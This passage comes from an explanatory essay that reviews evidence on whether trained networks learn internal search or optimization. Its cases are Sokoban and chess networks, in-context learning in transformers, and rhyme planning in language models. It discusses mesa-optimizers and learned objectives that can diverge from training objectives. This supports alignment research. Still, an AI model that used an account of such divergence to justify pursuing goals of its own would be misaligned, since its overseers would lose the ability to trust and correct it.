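| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
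| Recurrent network without a board layout | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Builds a small search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value Iteration Network | Passes values from square to square | 12% | 56% |

All three networks with built-in planning did worse than a plain convolutional network, as Sutton would have expected. A simpler path-finding task showed the full pattern he described, in which built-in structure helps early but a more general network overtakes it with more training. After a million steps, the Value Iteration Network, which has planning built in, solved 80% of the grids and the DRC solved 30%. After ten million, the DRC solved 99% and the Value Iteration Network 97%.

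Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and improve with more time to think. The DRC, trained on levels with four boxes, lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without a board-like layout gained nothing from waiting.

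This behaviour is suggestive, but heuristics that gradually refine an answer might also benefit from extra time.

### Reading and changing the plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC they had trained. They guessed that, for each square, the network might store the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever. Both depend on what the network will do later, so nobody can simply read them off the board.

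Bush and colleagues trained small linear probes to predict these facts from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions for all squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some routes had a gap.

The routes also changed in ways that look like search. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. In some levels, an obvious short route appeared first, turned out to be blocked and gave way to a longer one. In others, the network changed which box it was going to push to which target. The probes' predictions became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps, which gave it 15 more runs through its layers.

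To check that the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues also tried to change its plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe associates with "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, redirecting the player worked in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% when the patterns came from untrained probes. Redirecting a box worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32%.

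These levels were simple, made by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-drawn designs of each type. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on about 24,000 situations from difficult levels. They changed the stored direction of a box's next push to one of the three alternatives, and the box went the new way 49% of the time. The network tended not to follow alternatives that would have left the box obviously stuck, but at least one sensible alternative worked in 82.5% of cases. Changing the player's stored direction had little effect, so the plan seems to be mainly about boxes. In most cases, when the researchers stopped interfering, the network formed a better plan and followed it.

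This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probes found. The timing during training is also consistent with this. Bush and colleagues checked the network every million steps for the first 50 million, and found that it began to benefit from waiting at about the time the two facts became readable.

### Walking in circles to think

A trained DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. This can raise its expected score even though each step loses 0.1 points, because finishing a level earns 10. Four extra steps are worthwhile if they raise the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points, even ignoring the rewards for individual boxes.

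Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the circles give the network time to plan. Most circles start within the first five steps of a level, and making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions with an option to wait, which carried a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more waiting replaced circling, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

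On a 100-point measure of accuracy, the stored plan improved by 0.96 points a step while the network moved in circles and by 0.60 at comparable moments when it didn't. Six waiting steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. In the levels solved only with this extra time, the network would otherwise have put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which suggests that it had been acting on a plan for only part of the level.

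So training produced a planning process and a way to give it more time. The mechanism for gaining time could be simple, since a rule such as "keep moving harmlessly while the plan is incomplete" would be enough.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process to individual weights. Each of the DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and a channel is one of the stored numbers viewed across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. They call these path channels. One of them, for example, is strongly active on squares from which the network will push a box to the right. The process works roughly as follows:

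1. The weights that read the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the player. This creates the first short pieces of a route.
2. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, lengthen each piece from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some continue in a straight line and others turn a corner. The straight ones are stronger, so a route usually turns only when it can't go on.
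3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a route from running through them. Similar signals stop it at its target.
4. If a route reaches a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative activity back along it. This erases the last few steps and allows another branch to grow.
5. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.
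6. The routes for boxes pass into channels for the player's own movements. Further channels pick out the next step, and the network takes it.

When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the network stores the later push in a separate set of long-term channels until the first box has gone past.

The researchers tested this account by altering the network's activity. When they erased the information that the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. In a level with a dead end, they changed the negative activity at the wall to positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They also used the account to improve the network, which had trained on ten-by-ten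 boards, including the walls, and whose routes tended to fade on much larger ones. Making the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, so their account is incomplete. But they found the same kinds of kernel in four networks they trained from different random starting weights, so the method wasn't an accident of one training run.

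### Is the Sokoban network an internal optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC proves "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist. They also say they have located both the network's planning process and its learned value function. The term "agentic" distinguishes the DRC from von Oswald and colleagues' regression networks, because the DRC's planning process chooses actions that change the board.

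They list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what actions lead to, a way of choosing what to explore next, and a way of valuing the results. The evidence for the first three is good, although the model of actions is only partial. The network also represents alternative routes at once and eliminates some of them. It therefore seems fair to call this search in the broad sense that includes A*.

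The value function is harder to accept. All four of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 paper, which concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by comparing the values of several plans. That team had trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but it failed. The 2025 paper proposes that the values were in the path channels. In this account, targets add positive activity and obstacles add negative activity, both spread along a route, and the network chooses the route with the strongest activity.

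But this activity is also the route itself, so the network has no separate score for a plan. It doesn't measure a route's length either, even though training penalized every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. If each end grows by one square per round, a six-square route is complete after three rounds, while a ten-square route needs five. By then, the shorter route has probably suppressed the longer one. When routes tie, the choice can depend on which direction happens to have larger weights.

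Breadth-first search, which explores evenly outwards from its starting point, also finds short routes without scoring them. It needs only a test for whether it has reached the goal. The DRC has something like this test, spread over the weights that respond to targets and walls. It is debatable whether that counts as the explicit objective required by Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an internal optimizer. The DRC therefore seems to be a clear case of learned search but only a borderline internal optimizer.

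If we accept the path channels as an internal objective, that objective differs from the training objective because it ignores the number of steps, which the training objective penalizes. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. It hardly shows in normal play, but they used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes.

The network's search is retargetable in a narrow way, because it takes the targets' positions as input and plans towards them wherever they are. None of this evidence implies a goal outside the puzzle. A stronger test would be to make the same search pursue something that training never rewarded, such as keeping boxes away from targets.

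### Chess without a tree search

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a plain network that was good at chess would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that played very well in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took ten million games that people had played on Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, which would take a single processor more than 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move.

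A short program plays by running the network once for every legal move and picking the move with the highest prediction. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero with its tree search (95.6%). Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in the training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

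"Without search" needs two qualifications. First, people wrote the program that compares the legal moves, and that program is itself a search one move deep. Smaller networks trained to name the best move in a single pass solved 66% of puzzles, compared with 83% for those that rated every move, though Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of this difference to rating moves providing more training examples. Second, the network tended not to make progress in winning positions, because it rated many moves as equally certain to win. When its top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the researchers checked this with Stockfish and let Stockfish choose among them.

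The result refutes the claim that strong chess requires a tree search written by people. It doesn't refute the claim by Hubinger and colleagues, which was about what the network would learn, and playing strength doesn't show whether the network looks ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in smaller networks while keeping the number of weights the same. Accuracy on puzzles was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with sixteen and 80% with thirty-two. More layers give a network room for more rounds of a search, but they also help it build complicated heuristics. If each added layer let a search look one move deeper, accuracy should probably have kept improving after sixteen layers.

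### What it means to learn from an engine

Each of the network's training labels summarizes what Stockfish found by searching through possible continuations. The designers removed the search from play but kept its results in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as distilling Stockfish's algorithm into a transformer.

This network is weak evidence for the argument from simple architectures because it never had to discover which moves were good. A player who learns only from wins and losses has to work out which of forty moves lost the game, but this network was trained on a separate evaluation of every move in half a billion positions. With that much guidance, training can closely fit a very large collection of heuristics, which lowers the likelihood ratio discussed earlier.

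On the other hand, distillation could encourage internal search, because a network may have to search in some positions to reproduce the results of a search. In a tournament between the programs, the network rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data rated 2711. With that gap, the network would score only about 9% of the points against Stockfish, which suggests that it has copied Stockfish incompletely.

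### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a different chess network, the one used by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The engine normally combines its network with a tree search, but the researchers removed the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It chooses a move in one forward pass and still has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Like the DRC, it stores separate information for each square.

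"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one example, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate. The paper counts each side's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should already affect its choice of first move.

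They tested this with activation patching: they ran the network on two slightly different positions and copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other. Copying the activity at the square of the third move, in a middle layer, reduced the odds of the right answer enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among 61 of the other squares, even the most influential would on average have lowered 50% only to about 37%.

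One component in a late layer often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million like it, would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues distinguish this from earlier findings about networks trained on lists of moves in chess or the board game Othello. Those networks had learned to keep track of the current board, which Leela receives as input. Leela represents future moves. But the researchers chose positions in which look-ahead was likely and Leela was right, and they followed only one line of play in each. They point out that they did not test whether Leela compares different lines, which many people would call search.

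Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Interfering with the squares that mattered to one line often made Leela choose the other, as we would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

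The effect of a future move depended heavily on the kind of position. The fifth move had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move, but almost none when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. A general tree search would not obviously behave this way. Cruz also found no significant direct effect of the opponent's replies when they landed on squares that no other move in the line landed on, although probes could detect some information about them. This is an important gap, because a chess search has to allow for the opponent's best reply. Leela may have learned several specialised look-ahead routines that share some components.

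The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied was also trained on the results of search, which weakens the case for calling its look-ahead a discovery. An earlier Leela network had played against itself with a tree search, and the network they studied learned to match the moves that this search preferred. The search did, however, use the project's own networks instead of an outside engine.

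### When habits override the look-ahead

Finding a search inside a network doesn't show that the search determines what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these "forgotten puzzles" led to checkmate, and about half of those took only two moves by the winning side.

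Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked, with the same patterns in somewhat weaker form. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Another part of the network, which predicts the result of the game, rated the position after the right move higher in 97% of cases.

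A general preference for safe play seems to have caused the failures. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the right line involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. The last layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. Adjusting the activity of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to those threats let it solve 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

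The training objective doesn't explain this. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's original training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move. Such positions probably never came up in training, and caution works well in most games. Without its last layer, the network would be rated about 600 points lower in general play.

This result supports the view that trained networks rely on heuristics, but it doesn't show that they contain nothing else. Leela computes the answer by looking ahead, and then a heuristic overrides it. The argument from simple architectures implies that search will replace heuristics once it works better, but here training kept both, and heuristics determined the move in some of the positions where search is most useful. The result also weakens any inference from search to goals, since someone who knew only that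 Leela looks ahead would expect it to play a checkmate in two, and in some positions it doesn't.

Other researchers have reported networks that don't learn the expected algorithm. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found networks doing arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on maze-solving networks, in which Knutson and colleagues argue that recurrent networks meant to improve with extra computation generalize poorly and fail to learn correct algorithms. The DRC, however, can solve many levels larger than any it trained on, so recurrence alone doesn't determine how well a network generalizes.

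### How simple these architectures are

The argument concerns simple architectures, but the networks with the best evidence of planning have structures that suit their tasks.

| Network | Structure that suits the task | Source of the training signal | Evidence of planning inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC (Sokoban) | Memory shaped like the board, local updates, repeated layers | Rewards from its own play | Plans that researchers read, changed and traced to weights |
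| Leela Chess Zero | A position for each square, and a code for which squares a piece can reach in one move | A tree search guided by an earlier network | Look-ahead in selected puzzles |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations | Very little, since it reads the board as a string of 77 symbols | Stockfish's search | Only its strong play |

Convolution and recurrence suit Sokoban very well, although Guez and colleagues regarded them as weak, common assumptions and neither contains a solution to the game. A push moves a box to a neighbouring square, and a convolution passes information between neighbouring squares, so one small set of weights can learn "if a box is going right from here, it will be on the next square". The architecture applies those weights repeatedly at every square, which turns a rule about one step into a route across the level. Training had to find the rule, but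 people designed the grid layout and the repetition into the network.

Comparisons between architectures suggest that having an internal layout that matches the board matters more than recurrence. A recurrent network without this layout solved 74% of levels, while a residual network, which has the layout but no recurrence, solved 96%. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network. On harder levels, a DRC with nine separate layers that ran once per move learned more slowly at first than the usual DRC, which has three layers repeated three times, but eventually solved slightly more levels (94% compared with 91.5%). The nine-layer network still kept its memory between moves, so this result doesn't show that a single forward pass would be enough.

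These results suggest that, to predict whether a network will learn to search, it is more useful to know how easily its architecture can represent and repeat one step of a search for the task than how simple the architecture is. The argument from simple architectures implies that the less people build in, the more likely training is to produce a search. But in Sokoban, the clearest search appeared in a network whose structure made each step of the search easy to learn. More built-in structure didn't always help, since all three networks with ready-made planning methods did worse than the plain convolutional network.

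A language model has recurrence only through the text it writes, and its layout doesn't resemble the problems people give it. The DRC is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce a planner, but it gives little idea of how often this happens. Researchers chose to study it because it already behaved like a planner. Bush and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

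## Evidence from language models and other transformers

Transformers that predict the next item in a sequence are among the most generic trained networks. Their layout isn't tailored to a particular task, and developers use much the same design for text, code and mathematical proofs. An internal optimizer in such a transformer would therefore support the argument from simple architectures better than one in a network laid out like a Sokoban board.

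### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The best evidence for a learned learning algorithm comes from the small transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence began with a random list of numbers, and a rule, such as a rotation, turned each list into the next. The researchers drew a new rule for every sequence, so to predict well, a network had to work out the current rule from the lists it had already seen instead of memorizing rules. In harder versions, the network saw only part of each list, or the rule was nonlinear.

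An attention layer compares the current item with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier items, giving more weight to those that match well. A gradient step on a regression problem turns out to be a sum of the same kind. In the earlier sequence 1, 2, 4, with a first guess of 0 for the multiplier Φ, the predictions for the second and third numbers are both 0, so the errors are 2 and 4. A simplified attention layer can multiply each error by the number before it and by the current number, 4, and add up the results:

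2 × 1 × 4 + 4 × 2 × 4 = 40

With a step size of 0.1, the layer predicts 4. One step of gradient descent would move Φ from 0 to 1 and give the same prediction, since 1 × 4 = 4. The layer does this without calculating Φ separately.

The right answer is 8, so one step falls well short. More layers could take more steps, but von Oswald and colleagues also describe a faster method, in which several layers first rescale the inputs so that a single step is enough. Here this means dividing the sum, 40, by 1² + 2² = 5 instead of multiplying it by 0.1, which gives 8. When the items are lists of numbers, the division becomes inverting a matrix, which successive layers can approximate more and more closely.

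For this to work, each position has to hold both an item and the one before it. Standard transformers received only one item per position, but their first layer learned to build the pairs. A probe could recover the previous item from that layer's output almost perfectly.

The simplest networks matched the theory most closely. A single simplified layer ended up with almost exactly the weights that a gradient step requires. In a network with six simplified layers, the researchers could describe each attention head (one of a layer's parallel attention calculations) with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, but they found the formula hard to interpret. They therefore trained probes on each layer's activity to predict the next item in the sequence and the rescaled inputs that the faster method needs. Both predictions improved from layer to layer and as the sequence went on. The same happened in standard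 transformers, and one with seven layers predicted about as well as seven steps of the method.

The probe for the next item is weak evidence, because any network that refines its answer layer by layer would pass it. The probe for the rescaled inputs is stronger evidence, because few other methods would need those inputs, but it doesn't prove that later layers use them.

A critic on the Alignment Forum had raised two objections to an earlier paper, for which some of the same researchers trained networks directly on regression problems. The first was that an exact match between a simplified layer and a gradient step on a linear problem is less remarkable than it sounds, because the layer can do little except multiply and add, and the gradient step consists of nothing else. The second was that the deeper networks did not match ordinary gradient descent, and the researchers had to find a variant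 with an adjustable setting that did. The later work partly answers the second objection, because von Oswald and colleagues tuned their method to predict well, not to imitate the networks. The first objection still stands for the single layer, where the match is exact.

One finding suggests a connection with language models. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks separate regression examples, the error rose briefly before it fell, as it sometimes does when language models learn from examples. This seems to happen because the network pairs each question with its answer but also pairs that answer with the next question, so ten examples contain nine false pairs. An ordinary regression program given the same pairs showed the same initial rise in error.

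This evidence supports internal optimizers only in the sense that a network fits parameters during a forward pass, not in the senses that involve planning or lasting goals. Von Oswald and colleagues call their setup a toy model and say more work is needed outside that controlled setting.

### Tests on models trained on real text

A language model's in-context learning often looks quite different from regression. Given one line that says the capital of France is Paris and another that says the capital of England is London, a model will complete a third line about Germany with "Berlin". It had already learned that answer in training, and the examples only indicated that it should name capitals and not, for instance, write more questions. It isn't obvious what quantity gradient descent would adjust, using those two lines, to produce "Berlin".

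Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified layer can carry out gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) asked whether ordinary training on text produces a network that does so. They tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights.

Shen and colleagues' simplest argument is about the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order because it adds up their errors, but a language model's answers can change a good deal when the examples in its prompt are reordered. Shen and colleagues put eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders and found that the model's output probabilities varied much more when the examples were in the prompt than after gradient descent on the same examples. This held even for versions of gradient descent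 in which order can matter.

They also compared the two kinds of learning by giving the model up to eight examples in its input and separately training it on the same examples. The model's ten most likely words overlapped less between the two methods than between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. Training also needed far more data to reach similar accuracy. On the news task, training on 8 examples gave 42% accuracy and training on 512 gave 69%, which was comparable to in-context learning with only a few examples.

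These results are strong evidence that a language model doesn't treat its examples as extra training data for all its weights. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it updates a small model inside itself, because nobody knows where that model would be. Shen and colleagues tried training part of a single attention layer, but they could not test every possible part. They also object that some of the weight matrices in the theoretical construction are more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's contain far fewer values close to zero. This objection seems less convincing, because a network that stored mixtures of the same quantities could do the same calculation with hardly any zeros.

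One study seemed to have found the missing evidence in language models of up to a few billion weights. It reported that examples in the input changed the activity of attention layers in a similar direction to training on those examples. It scored this similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) showed in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that two completely random changes could score 0.25 if they were large enough, because the measure rescales the activity before comparing it.

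With a corrected measure, an untrained network scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets. On film reviews, for example, the untrained network scored 0.18 and the trained one 0.17. An untrained network can't learn from examples, so these scores are not evidence of a learned optimizer. On a second measure, which compares attention patterns, the trained network did better on three of the five datasets.

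Deutch and colleagues also explain why a close match was unlikely. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas gradient descent adjusts each layer according to its effect on later ones. When they tried a version of gradient descent with the same limit, the average score on the corrected measure rose from 0.10 to 0.17, still far below 1.

Language models can learn things from their input that were not in their training text. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) generated random curves and surfaces, gave models from the Qwen-3 family up to 49 points on each, and asked for the value at a new point. They compared the models with two other methods. The first copies the value of the nearest known point, which represents pure recall. The second is Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method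 that was given the family of functions the researchers had drawn from and comes close to the best possible result. The models' errors were well below those of copying and often approached those of the regression. Models with 14 billion weights did better than those with 8 billion, but increasing the size to 32 billion made no significant difference.

So in-context learning can do more than the Berlin example shows. With random functions, the models have to adapt to something new, which is evidence for internal optimizers in the sense of learning algorithms inside a network, though it doesn't identify the algorithm. Akata and colleagues tried to infer the models' assumptions from their predictions, which looked like those of a method that assumes rough functions. But the predictions of a regression method that assumes smooth functions looked that way too, and the result was less clear after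 a correction for this effect.

### From memorizing to learning to learn

Akata and colleagues tested finished models, so their experiment doesn't show what makes training produce a learner. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues varied the training in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They made thousands of tasks from a standard collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels. Every 3 might be labeled 7 in one task and 2 in another. A transformer saw a series of images with their labels and had to label the next image.

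The transformer memorized its tasks when it was trained on only a few, and it gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, but this did not help with new tasks. It learned new tasks from examples only when the network was large enough and had trained on at least 8,192 tasks. It could then also learn to classify pictures of clothing, though it had trained only on digits. A plain network that saw one image at a time never began learning new tasks from examples. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size.

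The table gives the accuracy on a new image after 99 examples. Guessing would give about 10%. All the methods that needed prior training had trained on digits. VSML is an earlier system whose structure makes general learning rules easier to find.

| Method | What people built in for learning | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Nothing specific | 74% | 62% | 19% |
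| LSTM, a recurrent network | Nothing specific | 25% | 28% | 12% |
| Gradient descent, one example at a time | The whole learning rule | 70% | 51% | 15% |
| VSML | Weights shared in a suitable pattern | 79% | 68% | 24% |

The transformer learned faster from these examples than gradient descent did, and nearly as well as the system designed for learning. A believer in the bitter lesson would hope for this kind of result. However, the recurrent network, which had just as little built in, did badly. Kirsch and colleagues compared architectures and found that the best predictor of success was how much information a network could carry from one example to the next. Its number of weights mattered less. A transformer can access stored activity for every item in its input, which gives a learning algorithm somewhere to keep what it has learned.

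Training often stalled, in one run for about 35,000 steps, before the error suddenly fell. Larger batches of tasks shortened the delay, and a larger number of distinct tasks lengthened it. The delay disappeared when the researchers used the same labelling for a fraction of each batch, apparently because the network could begin by memorizing something easy. Gradient descent again seems to need a first step that is useful by itself. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that natural language contains many such easy parts.

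These transformers adapt to tasks unlike any they trained on, which is strong evidence that they contain a learning algorithm. But Kirsch and colleagues deliberately trained them to learn from labelled examples, whereas language models train on internet text, which nobody designs as a series of labelled examples. They also measured mainly accuracy, so their results don't show whether the learned algorithm minimizes an error, applies a formula or compares new images with old ones.

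### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Early evidence about planning in language models comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers approximated the model's calculations with features, units that each tend to respond to one concept, and found that a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line.

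*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what happened when the researchers altered the model's features. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model was much more likely to end the line on another rhyme, and it changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", the model could end the line on "green", which doesn't rhyme. The model had therefore represented the last word before writing the line, and that representation affected the rest of the line.

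Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders can't reproduce them. Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a stricter test. A planning representation must cause the model to write a particular later word and also shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word. In "the capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this is not planning in their sense.

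Hanna and Ameisen looked for cases where the next word depends on a later one. To describe someone who handles financial records, for example, a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" rather than "a". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was right, and the two smallest always chose "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, models that had chosen "an" correctly did worse. When they multiplied those features by five in models that had failed, the error often disappeared. The same changes hardly affected the choice of "a", presumably because the models choose it by default.

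The models showed the same pattern when they had to choose between "there is" and "there are" before writing how many dogs were left. Familiarity with a stock phrase, which might explain the "an accountant" result, is a much less likely explanation here.

Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models mostly write couplets without long-range planning. How the second line will end has little effect on how the models start it. Features that mark the approaching end of a line then become active, and the model retrieves the sound it has to match from the first line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the stored sound with another, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no more likely than the original words did, so there was little sign that the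 model worked backwards from the ending.

In a minority of cases the model did prepare a short phrase, and a "night" feature was active before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen think this may be an early form of planning that becomes more reliable in larger models.

Maar and colleagues are much more confident. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated the average difference in its activity between lines ending in the two sounds and added it at one position near the end of the first line. One model had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that such planning is universal, even in models with a billion weights.

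Steering alone doesn't show that a model plans its rhyme ahead. Changing how the model represents the last word of the first line changes what the second line has to rhyme with, so a model that looked back only when it needed the rhyme would also switch to the new sound. A better test was to delete the first line and the final word of the second, then have the model fill in that final word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the rest of the second line did lead towards it. But a phrase such as "in the" would produce some of this effect even if the model chose its ending only a few words in advance.

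In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether models prepare the rhyme at the line break or keep using information from the earlier rhyme word. They trained probes on models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and in the largest model of each family the probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This changed the ending in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. At the most effective layer, it adopted the other rhyme 63% of the time, though with only five pairs of prompts the uncertainty range is 48% to 78%. Replacing the activity of just five attention heads had almost as much effect.

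In all the other models, including a Llama with 70 billion weights, the change had almost no effect. They still relied on the rhyme word itself, even though a probe could read the information at the line break. This shows why probes alone can't establish planning. Ma and Rui also ran their probes on ordinary text, where the probes predicted the word eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequency.

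The experiments support the idea that some language models are internal optimizers in the sense that they plan, but the planning is modest. Some models set a target a few words ahead and write towards it. None of the studies shows a model scoring several complete lines and keeping the best, and the target isn't a lasting goal, since the model keeps it for no longer than the couplet. Hanna and Ameisen add that the mechanisms for "an" and for rhymes are different. They expect a model to acquire planning piece by piece, for the tasks where it reduces the loss most. Planning of this kind is very different from a single search procedure that accepts any goal.

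### Arithmetic by heuristics

Arithmetic seems a more likely place to find a compact method, since people can state one in a few lines. Branwen had expected a network with enough text to learn addition itself. But Nikankin and colleagues found that the language models they examined relied on a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to particular patterns in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range, and each makes the answers that fit its pattern more likely.

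For example, a model might add 47 and 38 by combining two heuristics, one that favours answers from 80 to 89 and another that favours answers ending in 5, because 7 + 8 = 15. Each is of little use alone, but only 85 fits both. Neither heuristic carries a digit or adds column by column, yet an observer who saw only the answers could easily conclude that the model had learned the method taught in schools.

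The finding counts against an early step in the argument that networks search, the assumption that a short general method will displace a collection of special cases once the tasks are varied enough. Addition has an exceptionally short general method and almost unlimited examples, yet training produced heuristics. One possible reason is the limited depth of a forward pass, since the school method carries digits one at a time while heuristics can all run at once. The finding doesn't refute the claim that networks search, because adding two numbers requires no search.

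### Search in written reasoning

Planning badly seldom hurts a language model's predictions when it trains on text. If it guesses "a" where the text has "an", it still gets "an" as input for the next prediction and can go on to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own words. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, rewarding written reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

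Suppose a model is asked to make 26 from the numbers 3, 5 and 7, using each once. It might write that 5 × 7 − 3 is 32, which is too high, and then that 3 × 7 + 5 is 26. This is search even in the narrow sense of listing complete solutions, because the model has proposed two candidates, tested each against a criterion and kept the one that passed.

Rewards for correct answers can reinforce such behaviour without anyone demonstrating it. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the model can recognize a failure, five independent attempts solve the problem 83% of the time. If it can't tell good answers from bad ones, extra attempts don't help, and it succeeds only 30% of the time. So rewarding correct answers favours both trying again and the ability to check. Reasoning models often write that an approach has failed and begin another.

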